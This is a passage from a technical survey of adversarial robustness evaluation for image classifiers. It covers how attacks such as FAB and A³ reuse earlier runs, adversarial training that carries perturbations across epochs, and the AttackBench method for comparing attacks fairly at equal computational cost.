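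Croce and Hein compared 10 and 100 runs of FAB on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The extra runs lowered average robust accuracy from 46.2% to 45.5% in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and from 36.4% to 35.6% in the $\ell_2$ norm. In the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, accuracy fell further, from 33.3% to 29.5%. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the running time rose from 20 minutes to 3.4 hours. Every run chose its starting distance by the same rule, so these figures don't show how much that choice contributes.

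The winning entry in a 2025 competition reused whole solutions. As *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* explains, the task was to fool a network that sorts simulated particle collisions into two classes. The data had 5,000 rows of 87 numbers, and the score was

$$S = F\,e^{-20D},$$

where $F$ is the share of rows whose prediction changed and $D$ is the average size of the successful changes.

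In each of its 150 rounds, the attack started its 20 parallel runs as follows:

- One run started from the original data.
- One run started from the best solution so far.
- Eight runs started from random mixtures $wx + (1-w)x_{\text{best}}$ of the original and the best solution, with $w$ drawn between 0 and 1.
- Ten runs started from similar mixtures of the original and a random row of the opposite class.

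After each round, the runs had a 50% chance of continuing from where they were. The range of step sizes halved every five rounds.

Mixing in a row of the opposite class moves the starting point in a direction along which the prediction must eventually change, because the network classified every original row correctly. This helped most on the hardest rows, where the gradient was unreliable. Mixing would work less well in a standard image test, because most mixtures of two photographs lie far outside the allowed region, and projecting them back would remove most of the second photograph.

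A single run of 50,000 steps scored 0.934. One round of the full method (20 runs of 2,500 steps, plus a short follow-up to each) used about the same computation and scored 0.956. The first round has no earlier solution to reuse, so this gain presumably came from the varied starts and step sizes. All 150 rounds together scored 0.976. By then every prediction had changed, so the higher score implies that the average perturbation shrank from about 0.0022 to 0.0012. Nobody compared this with 150 independent rounds, which would also have improved the score.

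FAB and the competition entry both reuse successes to find smaller changes, but a test of robust accuracy at a fixed $\epsilon$ restarts only after failures, so it has no success to reuse. *MoCo-EA* (2026), an evolutionary attack, also needs earlier successes, because it joins two successful changes by a smooth curve shaped using gradients. After a failure, a tester could mix the original image with the failed point that had the highest loss, but if the loss is nearly linear between the two, a run from the mixture will probably climb back to the same failed point.

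### Keeping away from earlier endpoints

Avoiding earlier endpoints helps only if independent runs often repeat them. Suppose ten local maxima each attract a tenth of the starts, and only one of them is an adversarial example. Finding it takes ten independent runs on average, or 5.5 if no run repeats a maximum, so even perfect avoidance reduces the number of runs by less than half. The reduction is much larger if one bad maximum attracts 99% of the starts and the other 1% succeed. Success then takes 100 independent runs on average, but only about two with perfect avoidance.

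de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Redundant Restarts in Multimodal Global Optimization*, built such a method for general optimisation problems. They started from CMA-ES, an optimiser that uses no gradients. It draws batches of points from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. In one two-dimensional example with four optima, eight of twelve restarts ended at an optimum that an earlier run had already found.

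Their version, RR-CMA-ES, stores the end of each run as a tabu point. Later runs reject a candidate $x$ near a tabu point $T$ if

$$\frac{d(x, T)}{\sigma} < \gamma^{n}\,\delta_T.$$

Here $d$ is a distance adjusted for the distribution's shape, $\sigma$ is the distribution's current width and $\delta_T$ is the radius of the forbidden region. The number $n$ counts the candidates already rejected in the current batch, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so each rejection shrinks the region until the optimiser accepts a candidate. For example, with $\delta_T = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and every candidate at a scaled distance of 1.9, the optimiser rejects six and accepts the seventh. A tabu point gets a larger region if more runs have ended there.

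To decide whether two runs ended at the same optimum, the method checks up to ten points on the straight line between their endpoints. When an attack maximises a loss, a dip in the loss along this line indicates two separate maxima. Comparing every pair among 20 runs takes up to 1,900 forward passes, while the runs themselves take 4,000 passes, forward and backward combined, if each has 100 steps.

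de Nobel and colleagues tested 24 standard functions with 2 to 20 variables, and 16 more designed to have many optima. With the largest forbidden regions, far fewer runs ended at an optimum that was already known. Yet the optimiser's results improved only slightly, and only on some functions. On functions where good optima lie near one another, the forbidden regions could steer the search away from the best one.

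### Why avoidance may fail in pixel space

De Nobel and colleagues tested tabu points on functions of at most 20 variables, and none of the functions was a neural network, so we can only infer whether tabu points would help an attack on images. In thousands of dimensions, pixel distance is a poor way to tell a promising start from a repeated one.

Suppose an earlier run on a CIFAR-10 image ended at a corner of the allowed region, with every pixel changed by $\pm\epsilon$. The squared distance from a uniform random start to that corner averages $4\epsilon^2/3$ per pixel value, so the distance itself is about

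$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 3072}{3}} = 64\epsilon \approx 2.01$$

for $\epsilon = 8/255$, with a standard deviation of only 0.016. A forbidden region with a radius of 1.9 would reject almost no starts, and one with a radius of 2.1 would reject almost all of them.

Pushing runs apart after they have started may not help either, because Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs already end about as far apart as random points. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives similar evidence for an attack that doesn't use gradients. It repeated the attack on each image with 1,000 random seeds, and the runs ended with different changes, which varied in quality. Some pixels changed in only some of the runs. Pushing runs apart in pixel space could still save computation on a network where many starts reach the same endpoint.

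Repulsion between logits looks more promising, since uniform random starts have very similar logits. If earlier runs ended with logits $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(m)}$, a new run could maximise

$$L(x', y) - \lambda \sum_{r=1}^{m} e^{-\|z(x') - z^{(r)}\|^2/h},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the repulsion and $h$ its range. The penalty is large when the network's output resembles an earlier failure. It needs no extra passes through the network, and on CIFAR-10 it stores only ten numbers per run.

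This formula is an untested illustration. The best failed run may have stopped just short of the boundary between two classes, in which case the penalty could push later runs away from a nearby adversarial example. Reducing $\lambda$ to zero during the run would limit this effect. The method would also have to outperform ODI and a simple list of target classes, neither of which needs a record of earlier runs.

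### Runs that influence one another

There is almost no direct evidence on avoidance in white-box attacks. None of the attacks described here places new starts away from earlier failed runs on the same image. Some come close by letting several searches interact while they run.

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, attack 100 to 200 images together. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for image $i$ and $M$ the number of images. One version of their step is

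$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(g_i + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} K_{ij}\Big[g_j + \frac{2}{h}(x_i - x_j)\Big]\Big)\Big), \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/h}.$$

The term $g_j$ lets images share gradients, and the term $x_i - x_j$ pushes them apart. The constant $c$ sets the strength of both effects. The weight $K_{ij}$ is 1 for identical images and shrinks with distance. With the value of $h$ that Zheng and colleagues used, the weight is $1/M$ for a typical pair, so the other images have little influence. But the sign function turns even a tiny value into a full step, so the other images could still determine the direction of pixels whose own gradient is close to zero.

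On an adversarially trained MNIST network, 50 runs of this attack lowered accuracy to 88.79%, compared with 89.49% for 50 runs of PGD. On CIFAR-10, a single run lowered accuracy to 44.98%, compared with 45.09% for PGD. Croce and Hein later found the attack unreliable. Across 30 combinations of network and $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, 50 runs left average accuracy at 60.7%, while 100 runs of PGD left it at 46.1%.

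The searches that interact in this attack run on different images, so the results provide little evidence about restarts. The same formula could push apart 20 runs on one image, but it measures distance in pixels, and those runs would usually already be far apart by that measure.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses several searches on one image, but draws them together. The attacker sees only the network's outputs. Each search moves towards a weighted average of all the current points, with some random noise. If $f$ is the quantity to minimise, point $i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-\alpha f(x_i)}$. For two points with values of 1.0 and 1.2, the better one gets 55% of the weight when $\alpha = 1$ and 99.8% when $\alpha = 30$.

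In one setting, where the noise changed square patches of the image, a larger $\alpha$ made the attack stronger. The average was then close to the best single point, so the searches in effect gathered around the best result so far. This somewhat supports continuing from the best point rather than mixing several, at least when the attacker has no gradients.

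## Learning from runs on other inputs and earlier models

The attacks described so far use, at most, information from earlier runs on the same image. But a tester usually attacks thousands of images on one network, and what worked on one image may work on another. Developers who use adversarial training can also learn from attacks on earlier versions of the network, because they attack each training image again in every epoch, and the network changes only a little between epochs.

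### Directions that worked on other images

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which learns from other images in two ways. Its first part builds on ODI, which begins each run by increasing a randomly weighted sum of the logits. To test whether some weights lead to success more often than others, Liu and colleagues attacked 11 defended networks with 50 ODI runs per image and averaged the weights of the successful runs. ODI draws each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, so the averages would be close to zero if the weights made no difference.

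The averages were not close to zero. On most networks, successful runs usually began by lowering the true class's logit and raising that of the class the network ended up predicting. On feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, two of the defences with imbalanced gradients, they usually began by raising both. On the regularisation defence, they began by raising the true class's logit and lowering that of the eventual wrong class, the opposite of what an attacker would expect. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in these unusual cases.

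A³ makes its first run on every image with ordinary ODI weights and collects the weight vectors $w$ of the successful runs in a set $W$. For each class $c$, it then computes

$$\kappa_c = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{w \in W} w_c\Big).$$

Later runs on the surviving images draw their weights according to these signs. The true class $y$ gets a small weight that usually has the learned sign, one randomly chosen wrong class $t$ gets a large weight that always has it, and the other classes get random weights:

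$$w_y \sim \begin{cases} U(-0.5,\ 0.1) & \text{if } \kappa_y < 0 \\ U(-0.1,\ 0.5) & \text{if } \kappa_y > 0, \end{cases} \qquad w_t = 0.8\,\kappa_t, \qquad w_j \sim U(-1, 1) \text{ for the rest.}$$

Suppose the three classes are, in order, the true class, the strongest rival and the second rival. Three runs succeed in the first round, with weights $(-0.6, 0.7, 0.1)$, $(-0.2, 0.4, -0.5)$ and $(0.3, 0.9, -0.2)$. These weights sum to $(-0.5, 2.0, -0.6)$, so the learned signs are minus, plus and minus. On the next image, the true class might get a weight of −0.3. If A³ picks the strongest rival as $t$, that class gets +0.8, and the second rival gets a random weight such as 0.4. The run then begins by lowering the true class's score and raising both rivals' scores. If A³ picks the second rival instead, that class gets −0.8 and the run begins by lowering its score.

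The example lists classes by their role because the sum makes little sense otherwise. If $c$ stood for "cat", the sum would mix pictures of cats, where cat is the true class, with many more pictures where it is a wrong class. The published formula can be read either way, but the paper's detailed plots order the wrong classes by their logits on the unaltered image.

For ten classes, A³ stores only ten signs, and it doesn't update them after the first round. It also ignores how strong each bias is, so an average weight of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.5. Chance alone moves the average by about 0.009 when there are 4,000 successes and by about 0.08 when there are 50, so on a small sample a weak bias could easily get the wrong sign. Most first-round successes also come from easy images that almost any start would have broken, and they provide little information about which direction would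 help on a borderline image. LAFEAT, another attack, learns much more by training extra modules for each defence. Liu and colleagues think this takes too much computation, and testers often don't have the training data.

Liu and colleagues tested the learned signs by comparing them with random weights and with the reverse of the learned directions. Each attack made five runs of 30 steps per image. The table gives robust accuracy on six of the 11 defences they tested.

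| Defence | Reversed directions | Random directions | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled-data network | 59.81% | 59.80% | 59.63% |
| Pre-trained network | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Regularisation | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

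Reversed directions did worst on all 11 defences, so the signs matter. But on seven of the 11, learned directions lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points more than random ones. A tester could probably get most of that gain without learning anything, because on ordinary defences the learned rule amounts to lowering the true class's score and raising another's. *Diversity can be Transferred* had already found that starting towards a chosen wrong class gained 0.12 points over random directions on CIFAR-10. Learning helped much more on adversarial interpolation and the regularisation defence, where a sensible guess about the direction would have been wrong. It gained over two points there.

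### Dropping the hardest images

The first part of A³ learns only from successes, and from successes on other images. Its second part is the one that uses failures. Before each new round of runs, A³ sorts the surviving images by their margin loss and drops those with the lowest values, which are furthest from being misclassified. The share dropped before round $r$ and the number of steps in that round are

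$$s_r = 0.1\,r, \qquad K_r = 25 + 5r,$$

counting the first round as $r = 0$. The number of steps stops growing at 50. Once the share reaches 90%, it rises more slowly, to 93.5% and then 97%.

| Round | Share of images dropped | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25 |
| 1 | 10% | 30 |
| 3 | 30% | 40 |
| 5 | 50% | 50 |
| 9 | 90% | 50 |
| 11 | 97% | 50 |

Each run also takes seven steps to find its starting point. If 1,000 images withstand every run and the shares refer to those images, the twelve rounds take about 254,000 gradient computations, compared with 609,000 if no images were dropped.

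Liu and colleagues tested on five defences whether the loss identifies the hard images. They attacked every image with 2,000 steps of ODI to find which ones would break, then repeated the attack and recorded where those images ranked by loss. After 100 steps, the breakable images were in roughly the top 60%, and later they moved into the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. A³'s schedule fits this pattern quite well. Each image has had 111 steps by the time A³ drops 30% of the images, and the remaining ones have had 438 by the time it drops 90%.

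However, this check counts an image as hard if ODI fails to break it in 2,000 steps, even if another attack would break it, so it can't show how many images breakable by other attacks the rule throws away. A ranking by loss alone also leaves out how the run reached that loss. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, the images that broke late were often those on which the attack had gained a lot by changing direction.

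### What dropping does to the measured accuracy

A dropped image still counts as robust, so the measured robust accuracy remains an upper bound on the true value, though it may be a looser one.

Suppose a test has 1,000 images, all classified correctly. The attack breaks 430, drops 550 along the way, and attacks the other 20 to the end without breaking them. The measured robust accuracy is 57.0%, counting the dropped images as survivors. If further runs would have broken 12 of the dropped images, they would have lowered the result to 55.8%, but 57.0% is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. If the tester instead left out the dropped images and reported that 20 out of 450 survived, the resulting 4.4% would not be a valid upper bound.

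The bound may be much looser for one defence than for another. If images break late on a defence, after a long stretch of low loss, the rule makes the attack miss more successes, and the defence looks more robust than it is. A dropped image is also more likely to be breakable than one that has withstood every run, so a tester shouldn't describe the two as equally well tested.

The rule also makes an image's result depend on the other images in the test. A borderline image might stay in the top 3% of one sample and get all twelve runs, but rank in the bottom half of another and get at most five. Two testers who use the same attack on the same network and image could therefore get different results because their other test images differ. The ranking also requires every image's loss, so all the images have to finish a round before the next round can start.

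### How well the two parts work together

Liu and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on nearly 50 defences. A³ gave lower robust accuracy on every one, by about 0.1 points on average, and used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 defences, with passes in millions for the whole test set.

| Defence | AutoAttack accuracy | A³ accuracy | AutoAttack passes, forward / backward | A³ passes, forward / backward |
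|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled-data network | 59.53% | 59.42% | 47.1 / 11.7 | 4.1 / 2.0 |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 53.01% | 42.0 / 10.4 | 3.6 / 1.8 |
| Feature scattering | 36.62% | 36.31% | 30.0 / 8.2 | 11.0 / 5.4 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 36.45% | 36.21% | 30.0 / 8.5 | 11.2 / 5.5 |

A³ saves some computation by leaving out Square Attack and FAB rather than by learning. But on the unlabelled-data network, AutoAttack's two APGD parts alone would compute about six million gradients. A³ computed two million, and it broke 11 more images than all four parts of AutoAttack did.

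The savings are much smaller on defences with imbalanced gradients. On feature scattering, AutoAttack used only 1.5 times as many backward passes as A³. A³ computed about 1,500 gradients per surviving image, compared with about 340 on the unlabelled-data network. The twelve rounds in the schedule would have needed only 2.3 million gradients even if every correctly classified image had survived them all, which is less than half the reported figure. A³ must therefore have run for much longer on this defence, although Liu and colleagues say they used the same settings throughout.

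On ImageNet networks, A³ used about 2.4 to 2.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. The networks' accuracy under A³ was up to 0.14 points lower than under AutoAttack, and on one of the defended networks it was the same.

To measure the effect of each part, Liu and colleagues added them one at a time to existing attacks, with a budget of 500 steps per image. Adding learned directions to plain PGD lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points on three ordinary defences, but most of that came from starting with ODI at all. When the attack already used ODI, learned directions lowered accuracy by only 0.04 to 0.15 points, and giving up on hopeless images lowered it by another 0.08 to 0.14. On feature scattering, learned directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and giving up on images lowered it by 1.2. Giving up on images therefore helped at least as much as learned directions on three of the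 four defences, because it left more steps for the remaining images.

### Perturbations that outlast an update

Adversarial training is well suited to reusing attacks because it attacks the same images in every epoch. In its standard form, each attack starts from scratch, and the developer discards the perturbation, the change the attack made to the image. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks took 2,027 minutes, including 1,813 for the attacks, while ordinary training took 55.

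*Adversarial Training for Free!*, by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), removes nearly all of the attack's extra computation. A backward pass through the network can give the gradient for the network's parameters and the gradient for the pixels at the same time. Standard adversarial training computes them separately, while free adversarial training uses one pass for both:

```
delta = 0
for (planned epochs / m) epochs:
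    for each minibatch of images x:
        repeat m times:
            compute both gradients at x + delta in one backward pass
            update the network's parameters
            delta = clip(delta + epsilon * sign(pixel gradient))
```

The method trains on the same small batch $m$ times in a row and keeps the perturbation between repeats, because one pass per image would give only a one-step attack. It divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total computation the same. The pixel gradient comes from the network as it was before the update, so each attack step is slightly out of date, but one update changes the network very little.

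On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$, free training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for adversarial training with seven-step attacks. Shafahi and colleagues then attacked both robust networks with ten PGD runs of 20 steps. The free network kept 46.33% accuracy, and the network trained on seven-step attacks kept 45.53%. On ImageNet with $\epsilon = 4/255$, free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy, while standard adversarial training with two-step attacks reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the method, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline.

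Free training keeps a perturbation for only a few updates at a time. Zheng and colleagues keep one for every training image from epoch to epoch, which works only if a perturbation made for one version of the network still fools the next. They found that adversarial examples from the three epochs before a given version kept over 93% of their effect on it, measured by either error rate or loss. Examples from networks trained the same way with different random seeds kept less.

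They next tested whether an attack can grow stronger by taking one step on each of many successive versions of the network. On MNIST, one step in each of 40 epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh attack of 35 steps on the final network. On CIFAR-10, one step in each of ten epochs did as well as 12 fresh steps. A step on an older version therefore raised the loss about as much as a step on the current one. The total number of steps hardly changes, but the developer gets a usable training example after every step instead of only at the end.

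Their method, ATTA, needs two precautions. Training usually shifts and flips images at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its image in the next epoch. ATTA records each shift or flip and reverses it before storing the perturbation. This step raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.55% to 50.96%. The network also changes quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless, so ATTA discards them every ten epochs and starts again near the original images.

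With one attack step per epoch, ATTA reached that 50.96% in 134 minutes, while standard training with ten steps reached 47.07% in 2,027 minutes. This fifteenfold speed-up overstates the benefit of reuse. With ten steps per epoch, ATTA took 690 minutes, about a third of the time standard training took with the same number of steps. Something other than reuse must explain this threefold difference, such as ATTA's short schedule of 40 epochs. The remaining factor of about five is roughly what one would expect from taking one step instead of ten. Both accuracy figures come from 20-step PGD, a fairly weak test.

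### Does the perturbation have to come from the same image?

When free training moves on to a new batch of images, it starts with the perturbations left over from the previous batch, which it made for entirely different pictures. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this kind of reuse against two others, using attacks of a single step. One version started from the previous batch's perturbations, another from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, and the third from a running total of the same image's past gradient signs:

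$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L), \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\eta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the starting perturbation in epoch $t$. This is momentum, as in an ordinary run, except that each step of the total comes from a different epoch.

At the best point in training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.47% with other images' perturbations, 47.94% with the same image's last perturbation and 49.00% with the running total. At the end of training, other images' perturbations gave slightly higher accuracy than the same image's last perturbation, at 47.17% to 46.83%. A perturbation from an unrelated image was therefore nearly as useful as one from the same image. One possible reason is that many images share a weakness, since researchers have found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. But a leftover perturbation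 may also help because it starts the attack far from the original image, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The later *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than 20 methods trained with the same network designs, schedules and data. The table shows five of them. Accuracy is under AutoAttack, and the time and memory figures are for Tiny ImageNet.

| Where each training attack starts | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Time in seconds | Memory in GB |
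|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh multi-step PGD, with averaged network weights | 50.49% | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.6 |
| One step from fresh, wide random noise | 47.77% | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.6 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.34% | 13.51% | 8,293 | 4.6 |
| One step from the image's own history | 49.89% | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.6 |
| One step from a universal perturbation | 49.44% | 18.90% | 10,994 | 4.6 |

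Free training did worse than a single step from random noise, so reuse alone doesn't guarantee a good result. This may be because it repeats each batch, which leaves fewer passes through the data. Starting from an image's own history nearly matched multi-step training in well under half the time, but that method also has an extra training term that may explain some of its success. Universal perturbations scored within half a point of that method on CIFAR-10 and within 0.65 points on Tiny ImageNet, and needed a quarter of the memory.

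Memory would be a serious obstacle on larger datasets. Storing one perturbation for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 770 gigabytes, at 150,000 values per image and four bytes per value.

### Old examples as training data

*MemLoss* also keeps adversarial examples from earlier epochs, but it trains on them directly instead of starting new attacks from them. It adds a term to the TRADES loss for the examples $x'_k$ from each of the last $K$ epochs:

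$$\sum_{k=n-K}^{n-1} \beta_k \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'_k)\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x'_k)\big),$$

where $n$ is the current epoch, $\beta_k$ is a chosen weight, and KL measures how far the network's prediction on the old example differs from its prediction on the original image. The last factor concentrates training on examples that still fool the network. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on an old example, the factor is 0.1. If the probability is 0.2, the factor is 0.8.

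The method reuses old adversarial examples because later training undoes some of what a network learned from them. In a small demonstration with points in a plane, the paper shows that training in epoch 116 fitted the decision boundary to that epoch's adversarial examples but left it wrong for some from epoch 115. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that old examples keep most of their strength. The old examples don't have to be generated again, but training on them takes extra computation because each one needs its own pass through the network.

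### Why a test needs fresh starts

Developers can tolerate an attack that sometimes fails during training, because the aim is a good network and the attack runs again in the next epoch. In a test, however, failed attacks inflate the reported accuracy. Stored perturbations are especially risky in a test because the network has been trained to resist them.

In the one-input network with a V-shaped loss, a perturbation stored at $\delta = 1$ would never move, so the network would train on that one point in every epoch. A test attack resumed from that point would find no adversarial example, while one from a fresh random start would succeed half the time.

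Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a precaution against this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which uses PGD for a quite different purpose. They split a small language model's weight matrices into many simple components and trained a second network to estimate how important each component is for a given input. If a component really is unimportant, switching it off, fully or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. An adversary tests this by looking for the combination of settings that changes the output most. For a component with estimated importance $g$, the setting is

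$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

where 1 means fully on. The adversary controls $r$, which the paper calls a source. It can't touch a component with $g = 1$, it can set one with $g = 0$ to anything, and it can turn one with $g = 0.3$ down to 0.3 at most.

During training, the adversary keeps its sources from one batch of text to the next and improves them with three steps per batch. Bushnaq and colleagues place this in the same family as the training methods above. For evaluation, they draw new sources for every batch and take more steps, because the decomposition might learn to trap the persistent adversary at a local extremum, which would make the training loss useless as a measure. They describe the loss with fresh sources as stricter than the training loss and call it their most important metric.

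They describe the trap as hypothetical and don't report seeing one. Their two adversaries also differ in that the evaluation uses the same sources for every text in a batch, so that the adversary can't exploit noise in a single input. A gap between the two losses therefore wouldn't by itself show that the persistent sources had got stuck.

Direct evidence that a network can learn to defeat its own training attack comes from attacks that don't reuse earlier runs. Jia and colleagues trained networks with one-step attacks that started from either the original image or a random point. The training attack's success rate dropped suddenly, at epoch 20 with original-image starts and at epoch 74 with random starts. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to zero, so the training attack's lower success rate wrongly suggested a gain in robustness. Reusing stored perturbations as starting points prevented this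 collapse.

A tester can still safely use stored perturbations as additional starting points. When a new version of a network is released, the tester can first try the adversarial examples that broke the old version, which takes one forward pass each. If 4,000 images broke before and 90% of the old examples still work, only 400 of those images need new runs. Every success is an adversarial example for the new network, so the upper bound remains valid. The images that don't break this way need as many fresh starts as they would have had otherwise.

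Reusing saved examples can bias comparisons between versions of a model. If the tenth version is also tested on examples saved from the previous nine, while the first was tested only with fresh runs, the tenth will tend to have lower measured accuracy even if the two are equally robust. A fair comparison would test each version on the saved examples from all the versions.

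## Comparing the methods at equal cost

Comparisons between attacks can be as unfair as comparisons between models. A reported speed-up is the older attack's computation divided by the new attack's, so running the older attack with more computation than necessary inflates the speed-up.

### How a method can look ten times faster

Suppose a tester runs a 100-step attack on 1,000 images, and it breaks 950 of them after five steps on average. An older program completes every run regardless, which takes 100,000 gradients. A new program stops at the first success and needs

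$$950 \times 5 + 50 \times 100 = 9{,}750.$$

The new program is ten times faster even if the two attacks are otherwise identical. On a stronger network, where the attack breaks only 400 images, it is 1.6 times faster. Omitting the check for success therefore distorts comparisons most on weak defences.

AutoAttack doesn't seem to stop a run as soon as it succeeds. Melis and colleagues counted its forward and backward passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a WideResNet, the first APGD run averaged 196 passes per image, and by the end of that run the network misclassified 29% of the images. Stopping at the first success would have reduced the average to about 150 passes.

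Comparing against a slow attack has a larger effect on the reported speedup. On the same network, all of AutoAttack took 6,683 passes per image, while its two APGD attacks alone took 1,440 and broke the same number of images. A new method that broke as many with 668 passes would be ten times faster than AutoAttack, but only 2.2 times faster than the two APGD attacks.

### What has to be equal

Counting steps isn't enough, because the amount of work per step can vary. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that some attacks add restarts or an internal search for good settings. The same attack can also differ between libraries. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do.

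Forward and backward passes also take different amounts of time. The timings from Melis and colleagues imply that a backward pass took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as a forward pass, depending on the network. Square Attack uses no backward passes, so counting only those would put its compute at zero, even though it took about half of AutoAttack's total time on the WideResNet.

Attacks must use the same loss if the comparison is meant to test anything other than the loss. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 100-step PGD with several losses on the same networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 70.65% with cross-entropy, 68.62% with the margin loss and 68.47% with a margin computed from probabilities. Replacing cross-entropy with either margin loss lowered accuracy by about two points,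 which is more than most methods with memory achieve on ordinary defences.

The comparison must also use the same network and test images for each method. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, for example, tested 1,000 restarts on a smaller sample of images than the single run, with 1,000 times as many gradients per image. This test therefore doesn't show that restarts efficiently find the images that one run misses.

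### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built a benchmark that enforces these conditions. It gives every attack the same networks and images, and a budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack has used them all, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack keeps running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, in case the attack returns a worse one.

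The benchmark measures how small a change each attack needs. An attack designed for a fixed $\epsilon$, such as PGD, therefore has to search for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which it succeeds. It doubles $\epsilon$ after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and a larger one that succeeds, then narrows the range between them. The search tests ten values of $\epsilon$, which leaves about 200 passes for each.

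To score an attack $a$, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ against $\epsilon$ and compute the area under the curve:

$$A_a = \int_0^{\epsilon_0} \rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

A stronger attack has a smaller area. The reference is an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image. Its area is $A_*$, and $\epsilon_0$ is the point where its curve reaches zero. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images, the attack's optimality is

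$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_0 = 10$, in units of 1/255, so that $\rho\,\epsilon_0 = 9$. If the best attack's area is 3 and another attack's is 3.6, the second attack has an optimality of $(9 - 3.6)/(9 - 3) = 5.4/6 = 90\%$. The final score averages this over the networks. The score is relative to the attacks tested, so smaller changes could still exist even if an attack scores 100%.

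Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6%, ordinary APGD 97.5% and the best version of PGD 93.2%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and only some used momentum.

Results often differed more between versions of one attack than between attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_1$ norm, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute the drop to restarts, because ART makes five random starts by default and the original makes one. Five runs of 200 passes can use 1,000 passes on one value of $\epsilon$, so the attack may use up its budget after two values. This is a drawback of restarts, but the benchmark overstates it for a tester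 who has already fixed $\epsilon$ and doesn't need to search for it.

On ImageNet in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, APGD scored 97% in one library, which used the DLR loss, and 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy. The choice of loss may not fully explain the gap, since the original code scored well on CIFAR-10.

The paper announces five programming errors and describes three:

- The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified after initialisation.
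- The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool fails when an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's version of the fast minimum-norm attack crashes in the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts changed pixels, because its projection step reads outside an array.

Attacks that used the same number of passes also took different amounts of time. Two attacks on ImageNet each used 1,990 passes per image, but one took 334 seconds and the other 1,294. They ran on a shared cluster, so some of this difference may come from other users' jobs.

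Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, had earlier put time into the score directly. They defined the cost of an adversarial example as

$$B = \ell_p + \theta\,T,$$

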